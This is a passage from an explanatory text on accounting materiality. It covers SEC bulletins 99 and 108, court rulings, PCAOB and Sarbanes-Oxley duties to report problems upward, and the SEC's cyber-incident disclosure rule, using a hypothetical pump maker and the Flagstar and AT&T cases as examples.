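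Even with these layers, an audit can miss errors that are material only because of their nature. Both sets of standards state that it is not practical to design tests to find them. An auditor who designs tests around a $3 million threshold examines large accounts closely and small ones lightly, and may never reach a $150,000 payment to somebody's husband. The numerical threshold therefore determines most of what the auditor finds, and the qualitative factors mostly apply to errors already found.

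### Deliberate small errors

A known materiality threshold helps honest accountants, but it also helps people who want to keep misstatements just below it. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, complained about this in *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech at New York University in September 1998. Investors were punishing companies that missed profit forecasts by tiny amounts. Levitt had read of one large company that fell a penny short and lost more than 6% of its market value in a day. Under that kind of pressure, managers were adjusting the accounts to fit the forecast, and analysts sometimes encouraged them. When one finance chief warned an analyst that the company might be one to three cents short for the quarter, the analyst replied that such a bright executive could "move the numbers around and make it", according to CFO's *Misreporting Results* (1998).

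Levitt listed five accounting tricks, the fourth of which was the abuse of materiality. Some companies deliberately recorded errors within a set percentage, then dismissed them as negligible. Levitt asked why, if the errors were negligible, anyone would "work so hard" to create them. He knew of a Fortune 500 company that was told of a significant error by its auditors and justified leaving it uncorrected by citing a ceiling of 6% of earnings. He told the SEC's staff to publish guidance.

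An investor might not care about a random 1% error in profit, but a manager who deliberately creates a 1% error presumably knows some reason it matters.

### Staff Accounting Bulletin 99

The SEC staff issued the guidance in August 1999 as *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*. It is the staff's interpretation of the law, not a Commission rule, but companies have good reason to pay attention to it because the staff review their filings.

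The bulletin opens with a hypothetical company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor conclude that, since nothing is wrong by more than 5%, the errors are immaterial. The staff disagreed. They had no objection to 5% as a first step that supports a "preliminary assumption" that a smaller error is unlikely to be material. But relying only on a percentage, they wrote, "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The accountant must go on to consider all the circumstances, and the staff listed nine that could make a small error material:

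- The company could have measured the item exactly, as it can with a bill, and did not have to estimate it, as it would with the outcome of a lawsuit.
- The error hides a change in profit or in some other trend.
- It hides the fact that the company fell short of analysts' forecasts.
- It turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss.
- It concerns a part of the business that the company has singled out as important.
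- It affects whether the company is complying with regulations.
- It affects whether the company is keeping to the terms of its loans or other contracts.
- It increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.
- It helps to conceal something illegal.

Several of these factors involve a threshold near the company's results. Zero separates a loss from a profit, a loan contract may require a minimum level of profit, and a bonus or a forecast has its own target figure. A small error can be important because it moves the company from one side of the threshold to the other. A percentage compares the error with profit, so it does not show how close the company is to the threshold.

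Suppose the pump maker's only error is the $900,000 of sales recorded before the pumps had shipped. That is 1.1% of pre-tax profit and less than a quarter of overall materiality. The company has 20 million shares and pays tax at 21%, so its reported pre-tax profit of $80 million comes to $3.16 a share after tax. Analysts had forecast $3.14. The error added $711,000 after tax, or about 3.6 cents a share. Without it, the company would have earned $3.12 a share and missed the forecast by two cents, instead of reporting that it had beaten the forecast by two cents.

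The error meets at least two of the nine conditions, since it hides a missed forecast and the date a pump left the factory is a matter of record. It may meet more. The $900,000 would have secured managers' bonuses if those depended on beating $3.14, or concealed a breach of the loan terms if a bank could call in its loan when profit fell below $79.5 million.

None of these considerations automatically makes the error material. The staff wrote that they "may well" do so, and ISA 450, which has a similar list, adds that one of them does not necessarily make an error material. Still, investors in the pump maker would very likely care about this one.

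The forecast condition can apply to very small amounts. For the pump maker, one cent a share equals about $253,000 before tax, which is 0.3% of its profit and barely above the trivial amount. If unrounded earnings per share were close enough to the next cent, a few thousand dollars could decide whether the company met its forecast. An auditor cannot realistically search for errors that small and must rely on noticing that the company has met its forecast exactly.

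Almost all of the bulletin's conditions make small errors material. Later lists are more balanced. The PCAOB standard's 16 factors include the cost of correction and the imprecision of an estimate, which can count in favour of leaving an error alone. Under ISA 450, an auditor may even accept an error above the limit if it only puts an amount under the wrong balance sheet heading, is small relative to those headings, and doesn't affect profit or any important ratio.

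The staff treated the share price in a similarly lopsided way. If managers or auditors expect a known error to move the price a lot, they should take this into account. But if they expect no movement, the error may still be material. This is hard to reconcile with the Third Circuit's price rule.

The staff took up Levitt's argument about deliberate errors. Managers who falsify a figure presumably believe that investors will care about it, so intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, though it does not make the error material. The staff also thought investors would want to know if managers regularly misstated profit by amounts kept just below some percentage, because every profit figure the company published would then have a margin of error under management's control.

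The second half of the bulletin adds that a deliberate error can be illegal even if it is immaterial. A federal statute requires public companies to keep books that are accurate in "reasonable detail". What counts as reasonable depends on how prudent officials would run their own affairs, so a company can break this law with an error that investors would not find important. The staff did not want to treat every slip as an offence, and would therefore consider how the error arose, how clear the accounting rule was and what a correction would cost. They cited a 1981 remark by Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, that thousands of dollars should not ordinarily be spent "conserving hundreds". An accountant who leaves out an invoice to meet a forecast is at much greater legal risk than one who forgets it.

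### Errors that build up over several years

A small error repeated every year can also add up to a large one. Suppose the pump maker should have set aside $1 million a year for the past five years to clean up an old factory site, but never did. Each year's profit was $1 million too high, and the balance sheet now leaves out $5 million that the company will have to pay.

Accountants had two ways of measuring the error. The rollover method counts only the part that arose in this year's profit, which is $1 million, or 1.25%. The iron curtain method counts the whole error in the year-end balance sheet, which is $5 million, or 6.25%. The error is below the pump maker's $4 million limit by the first method and above it by the second. A company that used the rollover method could repeat the error indefinitely, because each year's $1 million would be under the limit.

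The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes cases in which a balance sheet error had grown so large that correcting it in a single year would have distorted that year's profit. Some of the companies concluded that the error should stay on the balance sheet permanently.

The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. Suppose the pump maker records the whole $5 million as a cost this year. The balance sheet is then right, so there is no error under this method. But only $1 million of the cost belongs to this year, so this year's profit is $4 million too low.

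The rollover method can also be the stricter of the two. In another of the staff's examples, a company records $110 of this year's revenue a year early, then records $50 of next year's revenue this year. At the end of this year, the amount customers owe is overstated by $50, which is the error under the iron curtain method. This year's revenue is missing $110 and includes an extra $50, so it is understated by $60, which is the error under the rollover method. If the limit were $55, only the rollover error would exceed it.

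To solve this, the staff asked companies to measure errors both ways and make a correction if either result is material. The pump maker would therefore have to correct its accounts. Putting the full $5 million into one year would distort that year's profit by about 5%, so the company would probably also have to correct the profits of earlier years by $1 million each, although the error was immaterial in each of them. It could do this the next time it published those years' figures, without amending the old reports.

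The international standard, ISA 450, is looser. It requires auditors to consider uncorrected errors from earlier years but allows more than one way of measuring them. An auditor outside the United States could in principle measure the pump maker's error at 1.25% and judge it immaterial.

### How courts have used Bulletin 99

The first important test was *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company*, a lawsuit by investors. The trial judge dismissed it because the disputed amount was only 1.7% of revenue, relying on a newspaper article that said most auditors and companies drew the line somewhere between 3% and 10%. In 2000 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed the dismissal. The SEC had filed a brief supporting the investors.

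Much of the decision concerns the base, the figure with which the disputed amount is compared. Citizens had received about $10.1 million in fees for helping to finance a Hungarian telephone business. According to the investors, Citizens earned them in 1995 but saved them for the first half of 1996 after finding that it could meet its 1995 forecasts without them. The trial judge had compared all the disputed fees for 1996, about $22 million, with a full year's revenue, against which they were negligible. The appeals court compared the fees with profit instead, because the investors claimed that they had no matching expenses and were almost pure profit. It also looked at shorter periods, because Citizens published quarterly results and boasted about them. In the first quarter of 1996, the fees came to $6.9 million, or 11.7% of pre-tax profit, more than twice the usual 5%.

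The court then considered the investors' allegations that the fees accounted for all of the growth in profit in the first half of 1996, and that without them Citizens would have missed analysts' forecasts and put its long run of rising profits at risk. These were two of the conditions on the SEC staff's list. Although the bulletin did not have the force of law, the judges found it "persuasive guidance" and thought it merely applied the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Basic* to financial results. The investors still had to prove their claims.

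The same court, the Second Circuit, went further in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), usually known as *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Investors alleged that when Blackstone, an investment firm, first sold shares to the public, its registration statement left out bad news about companies in which it had invested. One of them, Freescale, had lost an exclusive contract with Motorola.

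Nobody disputed the percentages this time. According to Parker Poe's *Is It Bigger Than a Breadbox* (2011), each investment was less than 3.5% of Blackstone's total assets. The trial judge also found that only one of six qualitative conditions from the bulletin was met, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Addresses Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Law* (2011) reported, and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed this decision too. According to a summary on Mondaq (2011), the trial judge erred in the qualitative analysis, including in finding that the omissions did not concern a significant part of Blackstone's business. One of the investments made up 9.4% of the assets of the firm's largest segment and was nearly three times the size of that segment's next largest investment.

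Blackstone asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin* (2011), it argued that the appeals court had considered only one segment instead of the business as a whole, even though an omission must significantly alter the total mix of information. The Court declined in October 2011.

The bulletin has also helped companies. In 2015 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against the Royal Bank of Scotland after considering both the percentages and the qualitative factors. According to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds* (2015), lawyers concluded that companies can still win on materiality before any evidence is heard.

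### A usable rule or a vague list

Critics complained from the start that the SEC's staff had replaced a usable rule with a vague list. Before 1999, a finance chief could quickly judge whether an error was material by dividing it by profit. Afterward, the finance chief had to weigh nine conditions, none of them decisive or given a stated weight, from a list the staff called incomplete. The staff also warned in the bulletin that the consequences could be "severe" if they later disagreed with the result.

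Some people were also annoyed that the staff insisted nothing had changed. The SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said in the SEC's *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999) that the bulletin "does not break any new ground". But WilmerHale told clients in *A Broader View of Materiality* that some of the staff's interpretations departed from current practice.

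Both sides were right, since 5% had never been the legal test but many accountants had treated it as one. The Supreme Court had rejected single-fact tests in 1988. In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, had declined to issue general percentages because it thought no formula could capture everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. FASB knew of one study that found auditors disagreeing about materiality and another that found many of them using 5% to 10% of net income. The largest accounting firms had formed a group on materiality in March 1998, and it had produced a paper on qualitative factors a month before Levitt's speech.

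The staff also kept the number as a starting point. The Second Circuit has since described 5% as "a good starting place", according to Paul, Weiss. Most errors are small, accidental and far from any threshold that matters, and the percentage still almost entirely determines whether they are material. The staff said explicitly that companies need not correct every clerical slip.

The complaint that the list is vague is fair for only some of the conditions. Checking whether an error turns a loss into a profit, brings a company up to its forecast, breaches the terms of a loan or triggers a bonus is about as easy as calculating a percentage. Judging whether an error hides a trend or affects an important part of the business is much harder. *Litwin* depended largely on whether an important part of the business was affected. The trial judge and the appeals court applied the same list to the same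 facts and reached opposite conclusions, so a finance chief could not have been expected to predict the result.

On the other hand, the precision of the old rule made it easy to abuse. The Fortune 500 company in Levitt's speech could excuse its error only because everyone knew the limit. A manager who does not know exactly how large an error will be tolerated has more reason not to create one, but the same uncertainty also burdens honest companies.

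The bulletin's list of factors has lasted. At a panel discussion 25 years after it came out, covered in Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, one speaker had asked many people whether any of the factors were missing or out of date and had heard of none. A couple of other panellists thought the guidance was sound but worried that managers might not be applying it properly.

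The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the revision of the international standard, ISA 320, to start in 2027, with a draft for public comment in 2028 and a final standard in 2029.

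## Reporting problems upward inside a company

If further testing turns up nothing more, the four errors that the pump maker left uncorrected can stay in its accounts. The audit committee will hear about them, but investors won't. Companies and their auditors have to take bad news to someone senior well before they have to publish it, because little is lost if directors look into a small problem that turns out to be nothing.

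A duty to report problems upward inside a company has a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a next step if the recipient does nothing. US law contains several such duties, which differ most in the next step.

### Three grades of control flaw

Auditors of larger US public companies give an opinion on internal controls as well as on the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) sorts the flaws they find into three grades:

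| Grade | Test | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The way a control is built or carried out does not let staff, doing their normal jobs, prevent or catch errors in time | Management, in writing. The audit committee learns that management has the list |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but "important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee the company's financial reporting | The audit committee and management, in writing |
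| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to prevent or catch, in time, a material misstatement in the annual or interim accounts | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and then the public, through the auditor's report |

The auditor has to deliver all the private messages before issuing the public report.

A flaw's severity depends on how likely it is to cause an error and how large that error could be, whether or not one has happened yet. Suppose the pump maker's software lets sales staff record a sale before the pumps leave the factory. This year the flaw caused an error of only $900,000. But the company sells about $50 million of pumps a month, so staff could have recorded far more than $4 million of January's sales in December. The flaw may well be a material weakness even though this year's error was small.

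This resembles the balancing of probability and magnitude in *Basic*, except that the PCAOB sets a minimum for each. The potential error has to be material and at least "reasonably possible", a term from FASB's rules on uncertain losses that means more than remote. Auditors don't have to put a percentage on the likelihood. They do have to consider flaws in combination, since several small ones affecting the same account can add up to a material weakness. They also have to consider other controls that might catch the error. If the finance office checked every December sale against shipping records, the software flaw would matter much less.

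A flaw in a company's internal controls counts as at least a significant deficiency if the audit committee ought to hear about it. The auditor therefore has to imagine what the committee would want to know, much as a judge imagines what would matter to a reasonable investor. The test sets no amount or probability, so the threshold can adapt to the company, but an auditor who is reluctant to raise a problem can easily decide that the committee wouldn't be interested.

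Only a material weakness has to be disclosed publicly. A single one requires the auditor to publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls, even if the accounts are right. If management left the weakness out of its published assessment, the auditor must say so in the report, describe the weakness there, and write to the audit committee about the omission. If the audit committee's oversight is ineffective, the auditor must tell the full board in writing.

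Auditors must report the lesser flaws they find, but they don't have to look for them. The PCAOB therefore tells them not to issue a report stating that they noted no such flaws, because readers could wrongly assume that the auditors had searched for them.

### What the audit committee learns about errors

The PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012) requires the auditor to give the audit committee the same list of uncorrected errors that management received. The pump maker's directors would see all four remaining errors. Either the auditor or management must also explain why the errors are immaterial, including the qualitative factors they considered. A director who sees $900,000 of early sales on the list can ask whether the company would have met its forecast without them.

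The auditor must also warn the committee that the errors, or whatever caused them, could make a future year's accounts materially wrong. This warning is meant for problems like the factory clean-up cost that the pump maker left out five years in a row, which was only a $1 million item on a list in the first year.

The committee hears about some corrected errors too. Once the pump maker fixed its $1.3 million warranty error, the published accounts did not show it. But the auditor still has to report a corrected error, unless it is clearly trivial, if the company might not have caught it without the audit. The auditor also has to discuss what the error implies about how the company prepares its accounts. Disagreements with management that could be significant must be reported as well, even if they have been settled.

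The auditor must have these conversations before issuing the report and keep a record of them, even the spoken ones. If something is urgent, the auditor can tell the committee's chair first and the other members later. The standard provides no further step if the committee reads the list and does nothing. This is reasonable for errors that really are immaterial, but it leaves the committee to rely mainly on its own questions to catch a wrong judgment.

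### Fraud of any size

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires executives to report some frauds however small they are. In each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in internal controls.

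Auditors separately require much the same disclosure. Under AS 2201, management must describe to them in writing any fraud that made the accounts materially wrong, and any smaller fraud by senior management or by employees with a significant role in internal control. If management refuses, the auditor must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Fraud of any size by senior management is also a sign of a material weakness in internal control.

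Suppose the pump maker's controller, who runs the accounting department, claims an $1,800 family holiday as a business trip. The audit committee has to hear about it, even though the sum is about a hundredth of the clearly trivial amount. Under this rule, the committee would not have to hear about a warehouse worker who stole $1,800 worth of pumps.

The amount of the holiday claim is a poor guide to its importance for the accounts. The controller approves accounting entries and answers the auditor's questions, so an auditor who learns that the controller lied about a trip has to question everything else the controller has said. The PCAOB's standard supports this reasoning. It treats controls as usually more likely to fail against fraud than against honest error, partly because managers can override controls or collude to get round them.

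If only material frauds had to go to the audit committee, managers would also be judging the importance of frauds committed by managers. Without that minimum, they only have to decide whether something was a fraud, though the controller may still call the claim a mistake. A finance chief who is committing the fraud can also sign a false certificate, so the rule works mainly when an honest officer finds out.

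Congress gave employees a way to report problems without going through dishonest officers. The U.S. Code requires the audit committee of every listed company to have procedures for employees to raise concerns about questionable accounting confidentially and anonymously. Employees can use these procedures without a manager's permission and without deciding whether the concern is material.

### Illegal acts and the one-day deadline

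Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in December 1995, covers what auditors must do if they come across signs of lawbreaking. The duty develops in steps:

1. The auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred. At this point it makes no difference whether the act seems material.
2. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, counting possible fines, penalties and damages.
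3. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential".
4. The auditor reports directly to the full board if three conditions hold. The act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management and the board have not put things right in good time, and the auditor would reasonably expect this failure to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
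5. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
6. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It may also resign, but it has to send the report either way.

Suppose one of the pump maker's sales managers paid a $60,000 bribe to win a contract abroad. The payment is well below the $200,000 threshold for trivial amounts, but the fine could run to millions. The act is therefore not inconsequential, and the auditor reports it to management and the audit committee. If the company dismisses the manager, records the likely fine and fixes its payment approvals, the process can stop there. Otherwise the auditor may have to report to the board. If the board receives that report on a Monday, the company has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't,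 the auditor has until Wednesday to do so.

The threshold for reporting a problem therefore rises with each step. Signs of a crime are enough to require the auditor to investigate, and anything that isn't clearly inconsequential goes to the audit committee. The matter is reported outside the company only if it is material and the people who could have fixed it did not.

"Illegal act" means a breach of any law or of any rule with the force of law, so the first steps apply more broadly than they appear to. The requirement to keep books accurate in reasonable detail comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which has no materiality clause. According to a meeting record published by the Center for Audit Quality (2019), Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, said before Bulletin 99 came out that auditors who find breaches of that Act should take them to the audit committee regardless of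 materiality, unless they are clearly inconsequential. The SEC's staff confirmed in the bulletin that such breaches trigger the section 10A duty, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*. So if a manager leaves a small invoice out of the accounts to meet a forecast, the auditor must report it upward, even if no investor would ever need to know.

Auditors have reason to hesitate before reporting a client that pays them. Congress therefore barred private lawsuits against an audit firm over what it says in a report to the SEC under these steps, and allowed the SEC to fine a firm that wilfully fails to make such a report, along with anyone else who caused the failure.

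### The lawyers' ladder

Lawyers see wrongdoing that auditors miss, because clients confide in them. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore required the SEC to write reporting rules for lawyers as well. These rules, Part 205 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), apply to lawyers who represent a company before the SEC or advise it on its SEC filings.

"Evidence of a material violation" triggers the duty to report. The violation can be a breach of securities law, a breach of a director's or manager's duty to the company, or something similar. The rule defines evidence indirectly, as credible evidence from which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer *not* to conclude that it is reasonably likely that a material violation has occurred, is under way or is about to occur.

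The double negative raises the threshold for reporting. Suppose the pump maker's outside lawyer finds emails suggesting that the finance chief deliberately hid the $150,000 payment to her husband's firm. If a careful lawyer could reasonably read the emails as evidence of an oversight, the duty to report does not arise, even if most careful lawyers would read them as evidence of concealment. Part 205 does not define "material", so whether a violation is material is also left to judgment.

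A lawyer who has such evidence must report it "forthwith" to the company's chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must investigate and either explain to the lawyer why there was no violation or take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must then report the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of directors who do not work for the company, or the whole board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the two officers would be futile can go straight to the directors.

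One weakness of the reporting ladder is what counts as an appropriate response. With the directors' consent, the company can hire a second lawyer to review the evidence. If that lawyer finds a "colorable" (roughly, arguable) defence, the first lawyer may not have to do anything more.

Part 205 also does not require the lawyer to report outside the company. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied with the company's response must explain why to the officers and directors, but need not tell the SEC. A company can instead set up a "qualified legal compliance committee", with at least one member of the audit committee and two or more other directors who are not employees. A lawyer who reports to this committee has done everything the rules require. The committee can then decide by majority vote to notify the SEC if the company fails, in a material way, to carry out its recommendations. This moves the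 decision to go outside the company from one lawyer, who owes the client confidentiality, to a group of directors.

### Comparing the four parts

| Problem | Trigger | First recipient | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant control deficiency | Auditor thinks it merits the overseers' attention | Audit committee | Before the audit report | Management must tell the auditor at the next audit that it is still unresolved |
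| Uncorrected errors | Anything above the clearly trivial amount | Management, then audit committee | Before the audit report | No set step |
| Fraud by managers or control staff | Any amount | Auditor and audit committee | Each quarterly and annual report | No set step |
| Illegal act found by the auditor | Signs that one may have occurred | Management and audit committee | As soon as practicable | Board, then SEC within one business day, if material |
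| Violation found by a lawyer | Credible evidence that it is material and reasonably likely | Chief legal officer | "Forthwith" | Audit committee or board |

Only reports to the SEC have a precise deadline, which is one day. For reports inside the company, the rules use phrases such as "as soon as practicable", which leave people time to find out what happened. By the time the one-day deadline applies, the auditor has finished investigating and the directors have had a chance to act, so there is little left to find out. The one-day period also starts when the board receives a report, and that date is hard to dispute.

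Several of the duties include a way to bypass a recipient who may be part of the problem, because otherwise the report could go to the person with the most to hide. The lawyer can skip the chief legal officer, the auditor can report above an ineffective audit committee, and an employee can write to the committee without telling a manager.

### Flagstar: the news arrived and nobody had to decide

Reporting a problem upward doesn't help if the recipients don't know that the decision is theirs. Between 22 November and 25 December 2021, attackers broke into the network of Flagstar, an American bank. They locked about 30% of its workstations and servers and stole the personal data of about 1.5 million people, according to the law firm Willkie's *SEC settles with Flagstar to resolve charges related to misleading cyber disclosures* (2024). In its annual report the following March, the bank told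 investors that cyberattacks "may interrupt our business", without saying that one already had. In June and August it reported unauthorised "access" to its network and customer data, although it knew by then that the attackers had taken data.

Flagstar settled with the SEC (2024) for $3.55 million in December 2024, without admitting or denying the findings. Most of the case concerned the misleading statements. But the SEC also found that the bank's procedures did not ensure that executives deciding on disclosure considered the information they needed to judge materiality.

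Those executives had received regular updates about the attack, but Flagstar's procedures did not set out how to decide whether it was material. According to the SEC's order, quoted in the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), the procedures gave no guidance on which factors to weigh, which executives had to make the judgment, or how to record it or pass it on to management.

Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, thought this was a thin basis for a charge. Its *SEC Caps 2024 with Another Cyber Enforcement Action* said the SEC had "quibbled" with the bank's policies although the right people were informed. The firm has a point about causation. Flagstar settled, so no court tested whether better procedures would have produced more accurate statements, and executives who knew that data had been taken could have said so without them. But regular updates can make it more likely that nobody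 assesses the information, since everyone who gets them can assume that someone else is doing it. The bank could have named one person to decide, and required a dated note of the decision, at almost no cost.

### Whether the duties work

The SEC receives fewer than ten Section 10A reports a year from a population of several thousand companies, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (March 2025). It had let its permission to collect the reports lapse in 2021, because federal paperwork rules do not count fewer than ten reports as a collection of information.

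This could mean that the duty works. A board that knows its auditor must otherwise go to the SEC has a strong reason to fix the problem first, and a company that does so never appears in the count. It could equally mean that auditors avoid the last steps, since each of the three conditions for going to the board depends on the auditor's own judgment. An auditor who decides that the effect is just short of material, or that the company's half-hearted response was adequate, has nothing to report. The count would be the same in both cases, and it also leaves out illegal acts that auditors never noticed.

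There is better evidence on the earlier steps, because the PCAOB inspects audits and can check whether the auditor told the committee what the rules require. Whitehouse (2016) reported in Compliance Week that the PCAOB found no failure to comply with its standard on audit committee communications in 93% of the audits it reviewed in its 2014 inspections. Auditors of small companies do worse. The PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications*, a later staff note for these auditors, says that staff continue to find "a large number of deficiencies". Among the most common were failures to tell the committee about all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses, and to provide the list of corrected errors.

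These lapses are more worrying than missing paperwork usually is, because the auditor had already identified the weakness and judged it serious enough to report, yet the message did not arrive. The staff recommend compulsory templates for each stage of the audit and a senior reviewer to check that the team has filled them in.

Inspections of this kind reveal little about weaknesses that the auditor missed or graded too low. Those tend to surface later, when the company discovers that its published figures were wrong. The PCAOB treats the correction of a material error in past accounts as a sign of a material weakness, so investors may learn about the weakness only after relying on the incorrect figures. The share of weaknesses that are disclosed only after such a correction would measure the grading system much better than the number of letters auditors send.

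## Cyber incident reports: a deadline that starts from a judgment

Flagstar's executives had no deadline for deciding whether the attack on their bank was material. Since 18 December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required most US public companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering a cybersecurity incident, and to report the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

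Suppose attackers lock the computers in the pump maker's factory on a Monday. On Thursday the finance chief learns that production will stop for two weeks, which puts about $25 million of sales at risk, and decides that investors would think this important. The report is due the following Wednesday. It must describe the material aspects of the attack's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact that has happened or is reasonably likely. If the finance chief spends another week gathering estimates before deciding, the report is due a week later. The company has then broken the rule only if the extra week was an unreasonable delay.

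### Why the deadline starts from the decision

In its release explaining the rule, the SEC (2023) accepted that most companies could not judge materiality on the day they discovered an attack, but it wanted faster and more uniform reports. Companies had been describing attacks in very different ways, and there was evidence that they underreported them. Late reports also left shares mispriced, so attackers, employees and others who knew about an incident could trade before the public heard. The SEC kept the Supreme Court's materiality test and added a deadline to it.

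Many companies objected that an early report might tip off attackers still inside the network, show other attackers where to look, or turn out to be a false alarm. The SEC responded by cutting what a report must contain, so companies need not say whether they have fixed the problem or give technical details that would hamper their response. It accepted that some risk of tipping off attackers remained, and thought late reports would cause far more mispricing of shares than occasional false alarms would. A company can delay its report if the Attorney General finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

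A few commenters asked the SEC for a numerical reporting threshold instead, such as a percentage of revenue or a fixed cost, but it kept the judgment standard. It also dropped its plan to make companies add up immaterial incidents, so a company doesn't have to total five small, unrelated break-ins the way the pump maker's auditor has to total small accounting errors. A series of related break-ins does count as one incident. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five trade groups for banks and securities firms complain that the SEC has never made clear what "related" means.

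Some commenters also said that a cyberattack differs from the other events reported on Form 8-K because the company doesn't control when it happens. The SEC answered that a finance chief's departure can be just as unexpected. This is true, but the more important difference is that a departure happens on a particular date, whereas a company can postpone deciding whether an attack is material by thinking about it for longer.

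### What companies filed

Companies used less of the extra time than one might expect. According to Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), the eleven that had filed by late March 2024 were reporting before they could analyse the financial effects. The SEC had assumed this analysis would usually come first.

By February 2025, 26 companies had filed, and Debevoise found that half of them had done so within 4.5 business days of *detecting* the incident. The mean was 7.88 days, so a few companies took much longer. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, which means they would have met the deadline even if they had judged the incident material the moment they detected it. This may be partly because 65% of the filers reported disrupted operations, which customers and suppliers often notice anyway. But filing that quickly also avoids any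 argument over whether a delay was unreasonable, and these companies seem to have replaced a vague deadline with a strict one of their own.

The companies filed quickly, but only seven of the 26 named a material impact in their first report, and two more did so in later amendments. The other 17 never did, although they had filed under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents."

The SEC's staff responded in May 2024. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, writing as head of the division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to report immaterial or undecided incidents under another heading, such as Item 8.01. This is the form's heading for other events, and companies use it voluntarily. Gerding worried that investors would take trivial attacks for serious ones, and serious ones for trivial, if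 every attack appeared under Item 1.05. The statement had no legal force, but companies followed it:

| Period | Filed under Item 1.05 | Filed under Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the rule to the statement | 17 | 6 (from January 2024) |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| Running total reported in May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

Companies filed roughly five reports a month under the two headings combined, both before and after the statement. The statement seems to have changed which heading companies used much more than how many attacks investors heard about. The Item 1.05 heading did become more informative. Of the 17 companies that used it before the statement, two named a material impact at the outset, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards.

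Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) shows the same shift, with 26 companies using Item 8.01 and 15 using Item 1.05 since April 2024. Both law firms read the same public documents, but Greenberg Traurig found no amended report that confirmed a material impact, while Debevoise counted two. Greenberg Traurig was probably looking only for effects on companies' finances.

The totals for May 2026 come from Compliance Hub, a website that reported on an update to Debevoise's tracker. Five companies filed under both headings, so the totals cover 74 separate companies. If Debevoise counted in the same way throughout, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the fifteen months after February 2025. That is a remarkably small number, and the evidence for it is weak because the totals are second-hand. But it was already clear in 2024 that voluntary reports outnumbered mandatory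 ones.

### Material, but with no material impact

AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, according to the filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). The stolen data included records of calls and texts by nearly all of its wireless customers over six months of 2022. AT&T reported the theft under Item 1.05 on 12 July, twelve weeks after learning of the claim. The Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June (Ervine, 2024, *Cyber Incidents*).

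AT&T reported that the theft had not had a material impact on its operations and was not reasonably likely to have one on its finances. The SEC's staff asked whether the incident was material. If it was, they wanted AT&T to describe every material impact, including harm to its reputation and customer relationships. If it wasn't, they wanted to know why AT&T had filed under Item 1.05.

AT&T replied that the incident was material. It argued that "material" is a broader idea than "material impact" because it depends on what investors think (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2024). It said shareholders would want to know that someone had taken the records of nearly every customer, whether or not the theft ever cost much, particularly given the risk to the company's reputation. The SEC's staff closed the file in August without accepting this argument, writing that it "appears inconsistent" to call an incident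 material because of reputational risk and then expect no material impact on reputation.

AT&T had a better argument than the staff allowed, though it put the argument differently. Under *Basic*, an unlikely event can be material because it would be disastrous. Suppose AT&T thought there was a 10% chance that customers would leave in large numbers. A reasonable investor would probably want to know, but few people would call that chance "reasonably likely", the phrase Item 1.05 uses for future impacts. An incident can therefore be material without having any impact that the company must describe.

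But the staff were right about the report itself. It discussed operations and finances. The reputational risk that had decided the question for AT&T seems to have come out only in the letters. An investor who read the report would have learned that the theft was material but not why. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had suggested making companies disclose the main factors behind their decisions, but the final rule does not require it.

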